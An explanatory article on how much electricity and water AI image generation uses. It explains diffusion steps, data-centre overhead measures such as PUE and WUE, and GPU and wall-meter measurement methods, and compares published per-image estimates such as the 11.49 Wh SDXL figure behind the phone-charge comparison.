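# The electricity and water used to generate AI images, and what companies disclose about it

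## What happens when an AI makes an image, and where do electricity and water come in?

AI image generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. People use them inside chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, through dedicated services such as Midjourney, or by downloading a model such as Stable Diffusion and running it on their own computer. Developers use electricity to train a model before they release it. Running the finished model, which is called inference, uses electricity again for every picture. In a data centre, nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. Many power plants also use water.

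Energy on this scale is measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules, and 1,000 watt-hours make one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills. Google assumes in its comparisons that a television uses 100 Wh in an hour, so 1 Wh would power a television for about 36 seconds.

### From prompt to picture

The best-documented generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over repeated steps. *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train such a model by adding noise to a real image, a little at a time, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to predict the reverse of each addition, so it can later turn pure noise into a new picture.

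A text encoder, a language model such as CLIP or T5, runs once to convert the prompt into numbers that guide the later stages. The program then fills a grid with random numbers. The grid is much smaller than the finished picture because most current models save computation by working on a compressed version of the image, called the latent representation. A denoising network takes in the whole grid and the encoded prompt, estimates how much of the grid is noise, and removes some of it, then repeats the process on the result. *LatentStore* (2026), a paper about storing AI-generated images, puts the usual number of these denoising steps at 20 to 50, though Bertazzini and colleagues note that some models need as few as two. After the last step, a decoder runs once to expand the grid into pixels. The decoder adds no randomness, so the same grid always gives the same picture on the same software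 and hardware.

Many models run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and use the difference to make the image follow the prompt more closely. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, roughly doubles the computation. Some models learn to imitate its effect with only one run per step.

The total work is then a simple sum:

prompt encoding + (number of steps × work per step) + decoding

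Only the denoising term grows with the number of steps. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (Iyengar, Han and colleagues, 2025) calculates this sum for several downloadable models. In Flux, one of these models, the denoising network has 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the text encoder 5 billion and the decoder 80 million. The text encoder runs only once, while the denoising network typically runs 10 to 50 times. Even at 10 steps, denoising accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic.

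That share comes from a calculation based on the models' designs, and timings on real hardware can be less lopsided. *Asuka-FM* (2026), a paper on training image generators with consumer hardware, reports that on one NVIDIA A40 processor each step took 1.387 seconds for a batch of images, and decoding took 4.82 seconds at 1024 × 1024 pixels, regardless of the number of steps. At 30 steps, denoising takes about 42 seconds and decoding is only a tenth of the total. At 4 steps, denoising takes 5.5 seconds and decoding is nearly half. Time is only a rough stand-in for energy, but the repeated steps probably also dominate energy use in ordinary models, and much less so in fast models retrained to finish in a handful of steps. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that the number of steps and the resolution affect energy use at least as much as the size of the model.

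Some newer commercial generators work at least partly by producing an image as a sequence of tokens, the small units in which language models produce text, with each token depending on the ones before it. In the basic version, an n × n grid of tokens takes n² passes through the network, one after another (*SSD*, 2026), so a 32 × 32 grid would take 1,024. OpenAI (2025) described the generator it built into GPT-4o as autoregressive, the technical term for this approach, and contrasted it with its older diffusion model, DALL·E. Some generators combine the two approaches. In GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, a 9-billion-parameter language model first writes tokens that fix the content and layout, and a 7-billion-parameter diffusion decoder then turns them into a detailed picture (The Decoder, *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens"*).

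It is harder to tell which of these designs the most popular services use now. OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model is diffusion, autoregressive or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the successor, does not describe the architecture either. It does describe other AI models that check each request before generation and each picture afterwards, so a commercial request takes more computation than running the image model alone.

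### From the processor to the grid

Most of this arithmetic runs on a GPU (graphics processing unit), a processor that performs many small calculations at once. The A100, the data-centre GPU that Iyengar and colleagues used for most of their tests, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. Diffusion tends to keep a GPU busy because its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate, whereas generating text often leaves the GPU idle while data arrives from memory.

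The GPU sits in a server alongside ordinary processors, memory and fans, and the servers stand in racks. An advanced rack is about the size of a large refrigerator. By 2027, one rack at its peak could draw as much power as 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

Servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity, and storage and networking equipment use about 5% each, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7% in efficient hyperscale (very large) data centres and over 30% in less efficient ones run by ordinary businesses. The equipment that converts and backs up the power supply also loses a little electricity as heat.

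The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that for each kWh used for computing, another 0.2 kWh goes to cooling, pumps, fans and power losses. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across the sites in its annual survey, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. Google reports 1.09 for its data centres in 2025. Large AI services presumably run mostly in larger, newer data centres, so the lower figures are likely a better guide to their overhead.

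PUE doesn't measure how well the servers use the electricity they receive, so a hall of idle machines can score very well. The result also depends on where the operator puts the meter. Masanet (2026) notes in *Estimating data center water use* that two of the three measurement categories in the international standard count some power losses, and sometimes fans in the racks, as computing, which gives a lower PUE for the same building.

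The climate effect of a watt-hour depends on how the grid generated it. Carbon intensity is the mass of carbon dioxide that a grid emits per kWh it supplies, usually including other greenhouse gases converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent. At 400 grams per kWh, 1 Wh corresponds to 0.4 grams. On a grid at 40 grams per kWh, the same model making the same image would use as much electricity but cause a tenth of the emissions.

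### Where the water goes

Masanet advises people to "follow the heat" to understand how a data centre uses water. In a conventional large site, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips. A loop of chilled water then takes the heat to a refrigeration machine, and another loop carries it outdoors, often to a cooling tower. In the tower, warm water falls through rising air and some of it evaporates, carrying heat away. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator has to regularly drain some of the remaining water and add fresh water.

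Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, a lake or the ground, and water consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it has evaporated. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) puts consumption in a cooling tower at roughly 80% of withdrawal when the water quality is good.

Power plants withdraw far more water than they consume. Many boil water to drive a turbine and need more water to condense the steam, and some pass river water through once and return it warmer. Li and colleagues give a US average of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed for each kWh generated. Both figures are correct, but a writer who chooses withdrawal will report a number fourteen times larger. Excluding hydropower, the values Masanet collects for different plants range from zero to over 200 litres per kWh for withdrawal, and from zero to under 5 for consumption.

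The usual measure of a data centre's on-site water use is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water used per kWh of computing electricity. Amazon's figure for 2025 was 0.12 and Google's was 1.15, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* (2026). Per watt-hour, that is about two drops of water for Amazon and roughly a quarter of a teaspoon for Google.

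Comparisons like this one need care because some companies base WUE on water withdrawal and others on consumption, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 summary by energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's group of a study funded by Amazon's cloud business. The summary calculates Google's value from withdrawals. Companies also almost never make clear how much of the water is recycled wastewater, and seven of the twenty large operators in the study publish no WUE.

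Even when a data centre's WUE is low or zero, generating its electricity uses water off-site. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the resources used to develop language models, describes a data centre with a closed cooling system that evaporated no water. The data centre's WUE was therefore zero, and all the water use counted in the study took place at power plants. The same is largely true when someone generates images on a home computer.

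A "closed loop" cooling system recirculates the same liquid, but some closed loops shed their heat by spraying water on the outside of the pipes, and that water evaporates. Masanet warns analysts not to assume that "closed loop" means zero water use. Filling the loops initially also takes water, though not much. For the chilled-water loop of a large data centre, with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, he estimates at most about 1.5 million litres, or what eight average American homes use indoors in a year.

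The alternative to evaporation is a dry cooler, which blows outdoor air over pipes like a car radiator. It needs almost no water, but it has usually needed more electricity, which raises the PUE and moves some of the water use to the power plant. Newer AI hardware may reduce this trade-off because it can run on warmer liquid. Masanet estimates that if the liquid entering the racks can be as hot as 45°C, a dry cooler can work in outdoor air of up to 40°C, and few places are hotter than that for long. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) gives a similarly positive view of warm-liquid systems, but argues that the choice between dry and evaporative cooling has to depend on the region, since water use matters more where water is scarce.

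### Who can measure any of this

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, because its developer has published its weights, or learned parameters. A researcher can run such a model on a known GPU, choose the number of steps, and record the energy it uses. Bertazzini and colleagues did this with 17 models on a single workstation. They left out DALL·E and Midjourney because they could not run either one themselves.

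Those two are closed models, which run only on servers that their owners control or rent. A customer can see the prompt and the picture and time the wait, but can't see the type of GPU, the number of steps (if any), the batch size or the location of the data centre unless the company publishes them. Other people can repeat and check a measurement of an open-weight model. However, a workstation in a university office has no cooling tower and no PUE, so anyone who wants a data-centre figure from a measurement made there has to assume the overhead. Only the company, or someone it gives access to, can take such measurements of a closed model.

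## How is the electricity behind one image measured?

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, so researchers measure the energy used to generate one image by recording the power from start to finish and adding it up over time. A GPU that draws a steady 700 watts for five seconds uses 3,500 joules, or 0.97 Wh. Published figures disagree largely because researchers put the meter in different places, and because some test fully loaded machines while others test machines that are half idle.

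### The sensor inside the GPU

Most measurements of image generators' electricity use start from a sensor that Nvidia builds into its GPUs. On recent cards, the current passes through a small resistor, and the voltage across it shows how much power the card is drawing. Programs read the result through Nvidia's management library, NVML.

Some cards also keep a running total of the energy they have used, like a household electricity meter, so a program can read the total before and after a job and subtract. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers this total to power readings averaged over one second, which blur short events. According to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), data-centre GPUs have the running total, but the workstation and consumer cards that most academic groups own don't. On those cards, software has to read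 the power many times and add up the readings.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the power readings on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. They found an error of about 5%, or 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700, although Nvidia claimed accuracy to within 5 watts. Timing caused larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor gives a new reading every 100 milliseconds, but that reading can cover only the last 25, leaving three quarters of the run unmeasured. When the researchers ran each of nine test programs once and didn't correct the readings, the measured energy was off by 39% on average. They reduced the error to about 5% by repeating each program for several seconds, adding short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of it, and discarding the earliest readings.

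An ordinary diffusion model probably suits this sensor fairly well, because it repeats the same step for several seconds at nearly constant power. A fast model that finishes in under a second is more likely to be measured inaccurately, unless the researcher generates many images in a row. The remaining 5% varies between GPUs but stays almost constant on any one GPU, so comparing two models on the same GPU is more reliable than comparing results from two laboratories.

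Researchers usually measure electricity use with existing software, and two common tools are CodeCarbon and Zeus. CodeCarbon adds together energy readings for the GPU and CPU and an assumed figure for memory. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) use Zeus in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* and count only the GPU's energy. They argue that GPUs account for 50–70% of the power provisioned in a data centre, and that GPU readings are easier to apply to other systems because the rest of the server varies more.

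A figure measured with CodeCarbon can include or leave out the power that hardware draws when idle, depending on how the tool is used. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) used a mode that attributes energy to a single program and so leaves out the server's idle power, which is substantial in a machine with eight H100s. In their tests of image generators, Iyengar and colleagues took a reading once a second, kept only the GPU's share and subtracted the power the GPU draws at rest. The result is the extra electricity an image requires on a GPU that is already switched on, which is less than the total the GPU uses while making the image.

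### A meter at the wall

A meter between the plug and the socket measures all the electricity a computer uses, including what the fans use and what the power supply loses. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used one to check CodeCarbon. It was a household energy meter of a kind that costs less than €10, with a camera pointed at its display and software to read the digits. The computer, a workstation with one RTX 4090 (a high-end consumer GPU), ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models.

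CodeCarbon's estimates followed the general pattern but were consistently 20–30% too low. A reading of 1 Wh on that machine therefore meant it had used about 1.25 to 1.43 Wh at the wall. Fischer concludes that earlier studies based on CodeCarbon underestimated energy use. They probably did, but the size of the error may differ on other machines, and none of the 50 models generates images.

A second check, on a data-centre server, found a smaller error. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) attached a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s and trained image classifiers on it. CodeCarbon's estimate was only about 10% too low because two larger errors nearly cancelled out. CodeCarbon allows 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, which came to 750 watts on this server, but the memory drew only 12. The idle server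 also drew 783 watts that the sensors on its GPUs, processors and memory did not account for. On a server with much less memory, CodeCarbon would have underestimated the total by far more.

In an earlier comparison on several machines, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) found that CodeCarbon reported between 80% and 102% of the metered energy. Together, the three checks suggest that CodeCarbon's readings are usually low, by up to 30%. This error is small compared with the differences between published figures for AI tasks, which can reach a factor of ten or more.

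Leaving out the rest of the server can matter more. In tests by Kocher and colleagues, the GPUs used less than half of the server's electricity, even when all four were working. But those tests ran training jobs that loaded the GPUs lightly. Image generators work a GPU much harder, so the GPUs' share of the electricity should be larger when a server is generating images.

A plug-in meter on a shared server can't separate the electricity used for one customer's image from the rest. For larger installations, Fischer suggests power strips that meter each outlet, but only the operator can install them.

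### Metering a whole fleet

An operator can also measure a service's total electricity use and divide it by the number of requests. Google did this for text prompts in its Gemini assistant, as Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. Google's engineers first listed every model that serves the assistant, including the small ones that classify and route prompts. They matched each model to the machines assigned to it and recorded power at those machines' power supplies. For each hour, they multiplied the average power by the time each machine was assigned to the model, including idle time. They then multiplied the result by the data centre's PUE and divided by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

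An image service could use the same method and divide by the number of images generated. The result would reflect the hardware and batch sizes the company actually uses, and the spare machines it keeps running for busy periods, none of which a laboratory can reproduce. But it would only be an average, not the electricity used by a particular request.

### Calculating without a meter

When no measurement is possible, analysts multiply the hardware's rated power by the running time. This nearly always overestimates the GPU's own energy use, because a GPU rarely draws its maximum power throughout a job. In the worst case Chung and colleagues found, a small code-writing model on an H100, the estimate was 4.1 times the measured value. GPUs running diffusion models draw close to their maximum power, so the overestimate should be much smaller for images.

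The same method can also underestimate energy use, because it leaves out most of the computer. Fischer tested a version that assumed the GPU drew a constant 300 watts. Compared with the wall meter, its estimates were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones. The whole workstation drew as much as 534 watts when running one language model.

More elaborate estimates start from the size of the AI model and the length of its output. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public services, compared EcoLogits, a calculator that works this way, with CodeCarbon over 31 runs. CodeCarbon's measurement was typically 0.9 times the EcoLogits estimate. This is encouraging, but CodeCarbon itself tends to read low, and the models were open-weight. For a closed model, the analyst has to guess many of the inputs, and the number of requests assumed to share a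 GPU can alone change the estimate severalfold. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) models the energy use of commercial text services. Its estimate for GPT-4o falls by about 45% when the assumed batch size rises from 4 requests to 8, and by another 43% when it rises from 8 to 16.

### What a figure counts

The list of what a figure includes is its measurement boundary. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI tasks use, from 13 sources, and recorded which of five components each one counts. For the 132 estimates that give an energy value, the results were:

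| Component | What it covers | Estimates that count it (of 132) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | The GPUs or similar chips that serve the request | 127 |
| Host server | Ordinary processors, memory and other parts around the accelerators | 112 |
| Idle capacity | Machines that are switched on but waiting for work | 1 in full, 17 in part or by approximation |
| Facility overhead | Cooling, power conversion and other loads in the building | 94, and 11 by approximation |
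| Manufacture | Making the hardware, spread over its working life | 0 |

Only seven estimates, from two sources, cover all four of the components that use electricity during operation. Five state no boundary at all.

These counts make the field look more thorough than it is. *How Hungry is AI?* supplies 91 of the 134 entries, so the totals for host servers and facility overhead largely reflect how one team modeled text services. Only four entries, from two sources, are about images, and TokWatt's value of 1.2 Wh for one image is based on three of those four entries.

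### Converting one boundary to another

To compare estimates, Bahi converts them to a common boundary that includes the accelerators, the host server and the facility overhead, but not idle machines or manufacturing. Bahi multiplies figures for accelerators alone by 1.72 and figures that already cover the server by 1.13, the median of four PUE values that the sources report or assume. All other figures are unchanged.

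Suppose a researcher generates an image and the GPU's sensor shows 1 Wh. Applying TokWatt's factor gives an estimate of 1.72 Wh for the data centre. Journalists at MIT Technology Review used a simpler rule, doubling the GPU's energy to allow for everything else, which gives 2 Wh. If the 1 Wh came from a meter on the whole server instead, only the building's overhead has to be added, and the result is 1.13 Wh. A reader therefore can't convert a reading into data-centre electricity without knowing where the meter was.

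The factor of 1.72 comes from Google's study of text prompts. Of the 0.24 Wh that Google reports for a typical prompt, accelerators used 0.14 Wh, the host 0.06, idle machines 0.02 and facility overhead 0.02. Dividing the total by the accelerators' energy use gives roughly 1.72. But that total includes idle machines, which TokWatt's common boundary is supposed to leave out. Without them, the factor would be about 1.57. The factor is also based on Google's own servers running text models. Generating images uses the accelerator more heavily, so the rest of the server may well add proportionally less.

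No single factor is likely to fit every system. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) predicted a whole system's energy use from GPU readings for twelve language models, with an average error of between 28% and 44%, depending on the model.

Conversion also doesn't correct errors in the reading. If CodeCarbon shows 1 Wh for a whole computer and is 20–30% too low, as in Fischer's tests, the equivalent in a data centre is about 1.4 to 1.6 Wh, not 1.13 Wh.

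Google's data show a more basic limit of the conversion factor, which can account for missing equipment but not for how busy the equipment was. Besides the full figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues calculated a narrow one of 0.10 Wh, meant to resemble a typical benchmark. It counts only active accelerators, and only in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Multiplying it by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, still well short of 0.24. Across the whole fleet, the accelerators used 0.14 Wh per prompt, and multiplying that by 1.72 does give 0.24, although this is hardly an independent test because the factor comes from the same study. The entire shortfall comes from the choice of data centres, whose machines were more fully loaded than average.

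### One image at a time, or many

A GPU draws some power whenever it is on, even when it is idle. *Where Do the Joules Go?* calls this static power, and explains that an underused GPU consumes it while making little progress. Services therefore group requests into batches, which spreads the static energy over more requests. A diffusion model starts and finishes all the images in a batch together, so the energy per image is the batch's energy divided by the number of images.

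Many studies generate one image at a time instead. The AI Energy Score, a rating scheme from the AI company Hugging Face, uses a batch size of 1 to test all models under the same conditions. Chung and colleagues object that real services don't run this way, and *Where Do the Joules Go?* adds that the practice inflates the results. Iyengar and colleagues also used a batch size of 1, reasoning that many deployments handle requests one after another.

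The objection is very strong for text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured language models on one H100 and found that processing 64 requests at a time instead of 1 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47.

Batching saves less energy for images, because generating even one keeps much of the GPU busy. Image services also can't combine as many requests, because each image takes a long time and customers are waiting. The closest comparison may be diffusion models that generate sound. *Diffused Responsibility* (2025) tested batches of 1 to 10 and found that larger batches saved energy at first. Beyond about 5, most models improved only slightly or even used a little more energy. Figures for images generated one at a time are probably too high for a busy service, but nowhere near 40 times too high. The error is likely to be largest for a small model on a large GPU, where one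 image leaves more of the chip unused.

Other benchmarks tend to underestimate the electricity a real service uses per image. The image figures in *Where Do the Joules Go?* come from whichever combination of batch size and number of GPUs used the least energy per image. A real service has to keep machines ready for surges in demand, and those machines use electricity while idle.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. It covers a quarter of the server that Kocher and colleagues tested, which is one H100 plus about 196 of the 783 watts that the sensors missed. It assumes that the GPU takes five seconds to make an image, drawing 700 watts as it does so, and that, like theirs, it draws 75 watts at rest. If the GPU makes images without a break, each uses about 1.24 Wh. If it waits five seconds between images, including the electricity used during the wait raises the total to 1.62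 Wh per image. The GPU's own sensor, read only while the GPU is working, would show 0.97 Wh in both cases.

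## How much electricity does one image take?

In most measurements of open-weight models, generating one image takes between about 0.2 and 3 Wh. Figures near the bottom of that range usually cover only the GPU, while those near the top include more of the machine or come from more demanding models. A much higher and well-known figure, 11.49 Wh, comes from a single model on a server where seven of the eight GPUs were idle. It led to the claim that generating an image takes as much energy as charging a phone.

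### The study behind the phone comparison

In *Power Hungry Processing* (2024; first version late 2023), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell measured the energy that 88 AI models used on ten tasks, including image generation. For each task, they picked the eight most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. They gave each image generator 1,000 prompts from each of three collections and ran every set ten times. They used CodeCarbon to record the energy used by the GPUs, processors and memory, but not by cooling.

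Image generation used an average of 2.9 Wh per image, with a median of 1.35 Wh. At that average, eight generators making 30,000 images each would use about 700 kWh, out of 755 kWh for the whole study. Image generation was one of the ten tasks tested but used roughly nine-tenths of the electricity.

The average is more than twice the median because the most energy-intensive model used 11.49 Wh per image, while the other seven averaged about 1.7 Wh. The paper gives the 11.49 Wh figure without naming the model, but it identifies Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) as the generator with the highest emissions. Since every model ran on the same grid, SDXL must also have used the most energy.

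The emissions figures in the paper by Luccioni and colleagues don't quite match its energy figures. The paper gives the local grid's carbon intensity as 297.6 grams per kWh. At that intensity, the 11.49 kWh needed to generate 1,000 SDXL images should have caused about 3,400 grams of emissions. The paper reports 1,594 grams, which implies an intensity of 139 grams per kWh. Its figures for language models imply the same lower intensity, so the software that calculated emissions probably used a different value for the grid. The energy figures don't depend on that value, so they are safer to quote.

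Two choices in the set-up made the energy figures higher than a busy service's would be. The researchers generated images one at a time, reasoning that real deployments vary and can't always group requests, though this probably makes only a moderate difference for images. According to a footnote, they also used only one of the server's eight A100 GPUs but included the power the other seven drew while idle.

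Idle GPUs could account for a large share of the total. An idle H100 drew 75 watts in tests by Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues. Seven GPUs idling at 75 watts each would draw 525 watts, more than the 400 watts Nvidia lists for a working A100. A100s may draw less than 75 watts when idle, but even at 50 watts each, seven would add 350 watts. Leaving out idle machines would also be wrong, though they accounted for only about a tenth of the electricity in Google's study of text prompts.

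Another problem with the phone comparison is that it changed between versions of the paper. The first version, as quoted by RobotToaster, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, equated 1,000 images from the least efficient model with 950 phone charges, or "nearly 1 charge per image generation". That calculation used a US Environmental Protection Agency figure of 0.012 kWh per charge. The agency changed its estimate in January 2024, and the published paper uses 0.022 kWh, which gives 522 charges per 1,000 images, or about half a charge each.

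So the claim halved even though the measurement didn't change. Both versions describe the model that used the most electricity of the eight. The median model used about 6% of a charge per image, at 0.022 kWh per charge, so one charge would cover 16 images.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

In May 2025 the journalists James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart published figures for a newer model in MIT Technology Review. Masley quotes the passage on images in the blog post *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, and criticises the article's framing but accepts its numbers. Wilkins reports the same results in *How Much Electricity It Actually Takes to Use AI May Surprise You*.

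Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a model with 2 billion parameters, used 1,141 joules (0.32 Wh) of GPU energy to generate a 1024 × 1024 pixel image. The journalists doubled this to 2,282 joules (0.63 Wh) to estimate total energy use. They had used the same rule for text, and had no estimate of the GPU's share of the total for diffusion models. Experts advised them to keep the rule because the difference was probably small.

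Doubling the number of denoising steps to 50 raised the total to 4,402 joules, or 1.22 Wh, about what a microwave oven uses in five and a half seconds. Wilkins describes this as doubling the quality of the image, but the picture may look only slightly better.

These two results also show roughly where the energy goes. On the GPU alone, the 25 extra steps used about 1,060 joules, or 42 joules each. If the first 25 steps used the same amount, about 80 of the original 1,141 joules went on everything else, including encoding the prompt and decoding the picture. Denoising would therefore have taken about 93% of the GPU's energy, consistent with the figure of over 90% that Iyengar and colleagues calculated for Flux at 10 steps.

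The figure of 4,402 joules is for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but TechRadar's *5 power-hungry appliances that use less energy than generating an image* soon gave it as the energy for one high-quality image from ChatGPT and attributed it to research into OpenAI's usage. In the passages that Masley quotes, the journalists warn that their numbers "cannot serve as a proxy" for the energy needed to run something like ChatGPT.

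### Results on newer GPUs

Hugging Face's AI Energy Score rating scheme lists 12 image generators tested in February 2025. The tests ran on an H100 GPU and counted only the GPU's energy. The results range from 0.19 to 1.64 Wh per image, with a median of 0.35 Wh.

SDXL again used the most electricity, but its 1.64 Wh was only a seventh of the 11.49 Wh that Luccioni and colleagues found. Luccioni also helped create the rating scheme, so rival groups with different aims can't explain the gap. Some of it comes from differences in what each measurement included. Applying the factors from TokWatt, Bahi's database, gives data-centre figures of 13 Wh for the older measurement and 2.8 Wh for the newer one, so the older figure is still more than four times as high.

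The seven idle GPUs probably account for much of the remaining difference. CodeCarbon's assumed figure for memory may also have added a lot on such a large server, and the older GPU and different software settings may have contributed. The published results don't show how much each factor contributed. For SDXL in a modern data centre, 2.8 Wh is the better estimate, though it may be a little high because the test didn't generate images in batches.

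The AI Energy Score's result for SD-Turbo, at the low end of its list, may also be misleading. The model used 0.19 Wh, about the same as several ordinary models, even though its developer trained it to produce an image in one to four steps. The test probably ran it for many more steps than it needs, in which case the result is a poor guide to its efficiency in normal use. The scheme added text models in December 2025, but its image results all date from February 2025 and don't include Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.5.

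*Where Do the Joules Go?* (January 2026) tests newer and larger image generators, with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters and 20 to 50 denoising steps, on the H100 GPU and its successor, the B200. In February 2026, ML.ENERGY's *Release* announced a public leaderboard with results from both GPUs. On the B200, with every model at its most energy-efficient settings, energy use per image varied by a factor of 20. Iyengar and colleagues found a wider spread, from 0.051 to 3.58 Wh, according to heise online's *AI Image Generators*.

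The newer GPU itself made only a modest difference. When both GPUs had to finish an image within the same time limit, the B200 used less energy in 18 of 21 comparisons, and the median saving was 15%. At worst it used 4% more, generally because a small model left much of the larger chip unused. If moving from the A100 to the H100 brought a similar saving, newer hardware explains very little of the gap between the two SDXL results.

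Size was also a poor guide to a model's energy use. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion. *Where Do the Joules Go?* attributes this largely to the number of steps, which was 50 for Hunyuan-DiT and 28 for Stable Diffusion. But multiplying billions of parameters by steps gives 75 for Hunyuan-DiT and 227 for Stable Diffusion, so on this crude measure the larger model should still have used three times as much energy. Something else about the smaller model, such as its design or how efficiently its software uses the GPU, must also have raised its consumption.

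Video takes far more energy than any of these images. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, one clip took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules on the GPU, or 7 to 322 Wh. Even the lowest figure is more than 20 times the GPU energy of a 25-step image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The highest was for HunyuanVideo, which produced 129 frames at 720p. MIT Technology Review's figure for a five-second clip from another model was higher, at 3.4 million joules, or 944 Wh, though about half of that is the allowance for the rest of the data centre. Masley writes that many readers told him they doubted the figure was so large.

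### Where TokWatt's 1.2 Wh comes from

TokWatt gives a reference value of 1.2 Wh for one image, with a range of 0.63 to 13 Wh. The range is based on three estimates, all from MIT Technology Review and Luccioni and colleagues, so it does not summarize the whole field.

Bahi takes the median of three estimates, which is 1.22 Wh before rounding. This equals the 4,402 joules measured for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium at 50 steps. The bottom of the range, 0.63 Wh, matches the same model at 25 steps. The top matches the 11.49 Wh for SDXL, multiplied by 1.13 to account for the building's overhead. The reference value is therefore twice a single measurement of one model from 2024.

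TokWatt's range also starts above some of the available evidence, because it doesn't include the AI Energy Score's image results. The lightest model in those results used 0.19 Wh on the GPU. TokWatt's own conversion factor would make this about 0.32 Wh, half the bottom of its range.

Bahi also recalculated the reference values under four alternative sets of assumptions. The image value stayed at 1.22 Wh every time, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because the procedure leaves the middle estimate unchanged on the grounds that the journalists had already doubled it. Applying TokWatt's usual factor of 1.72 to the journalists' GPU reading would have given about 1.05 Wh.

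The 1.2 Wh figure is still reasonable for a mid-sized 2024 model running 50 steps, and it is in line with the other measurements. It is a much weaker guide to the average image generated in late 2026, because many images come from commercial models that nobody outside the companies has measured.

### The measurements side by side

The table gives each result as measured, except where it says that the GPU's energy was doubled. Rows with different boundaries aren't directly comparable.

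| Model | Hardware | What the figure counts | Wh per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight popular models, median | One working A100 in an eight-GPU server | All eight GPUs, processors and memory | 1.35 | Luccioni and colleagues |
| Eight popular models, average | Same | Same | 2.91 | Luccioni and colleagues |
| SDXL | Same | Same | 11.49 | Luccioni and colleagues |
| SDXL | H100 | GPU only | 1.64 | AI Energy Score |
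| Stable Cascade | H100 | GPU only | 1.21 | AI Energy Score |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | H100 | GPU only | 0.53 | AI Energy Score |
| Mitsua Diffusion One | H100 | GPU only | 0.19 | AI Energy Score |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 25 steps | – | GPU only | 0.32 | MIT Technology Review, in Masley |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 25 steps | – | GPU, doubled | 0.63 | MIT Technology Review, in Masley |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 50 steps | – | GPU, doubled | 1.22 | MIT Technology Review, in Masley |

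The figures in the GPU-only rows are reasonably close, given how much the models differ. Multiplying them by TokWatt's factor of 1.72 gives roughly 0.3 to 2.8 Wh per image in a data centre.

### Compared with text

Luccioni and colleagues found that generating an image took, on average, over 60 times as much energy as generating ten tokens of text, which is less than a sentence. An ordinary chatbot answer is many times longer, so the energy gap between an image and an answer is much smaller.

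TokWatt's reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 4.7 Wh for an answer from a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate working first. On these figures, one image uses about 3.6 times as much electricity as a short answer and about a quarter as much as a reasoning answer.

The evidence for the three values is uneven. The short-answer value draws on seven estimates, including Google's measurement of its own service, and five of them fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The reasoning value draws on ten estimates that range from 1.1 to 34 Wh, nine of which come from the modelling in *How Hungry is AI?*. The image value describes an open-weight model, so comparing it with the short-answer value means comparing a downloadable image generator with commercial chatbots.

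Measurements of open-weight text models also place an image between an ordinary chatbot answer and a long reasoning answer. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, ordinary conversational answers averaged 717 tokens and took 184 joules (0.05 Wh) on the GPU. Reasoning models' answers to hard science questions averaged 6,988 tokens and took 4,625 joules (1.28 Wh). Stable Diffusion 3 Medium used 1,141 joules for a 25-step image, about six times as much as the conversational answer and a quarter as much as the reasoning answer. The sixfold gap may be overstated because the text models ran at their most energy-efficient settings, which usually means large batches.

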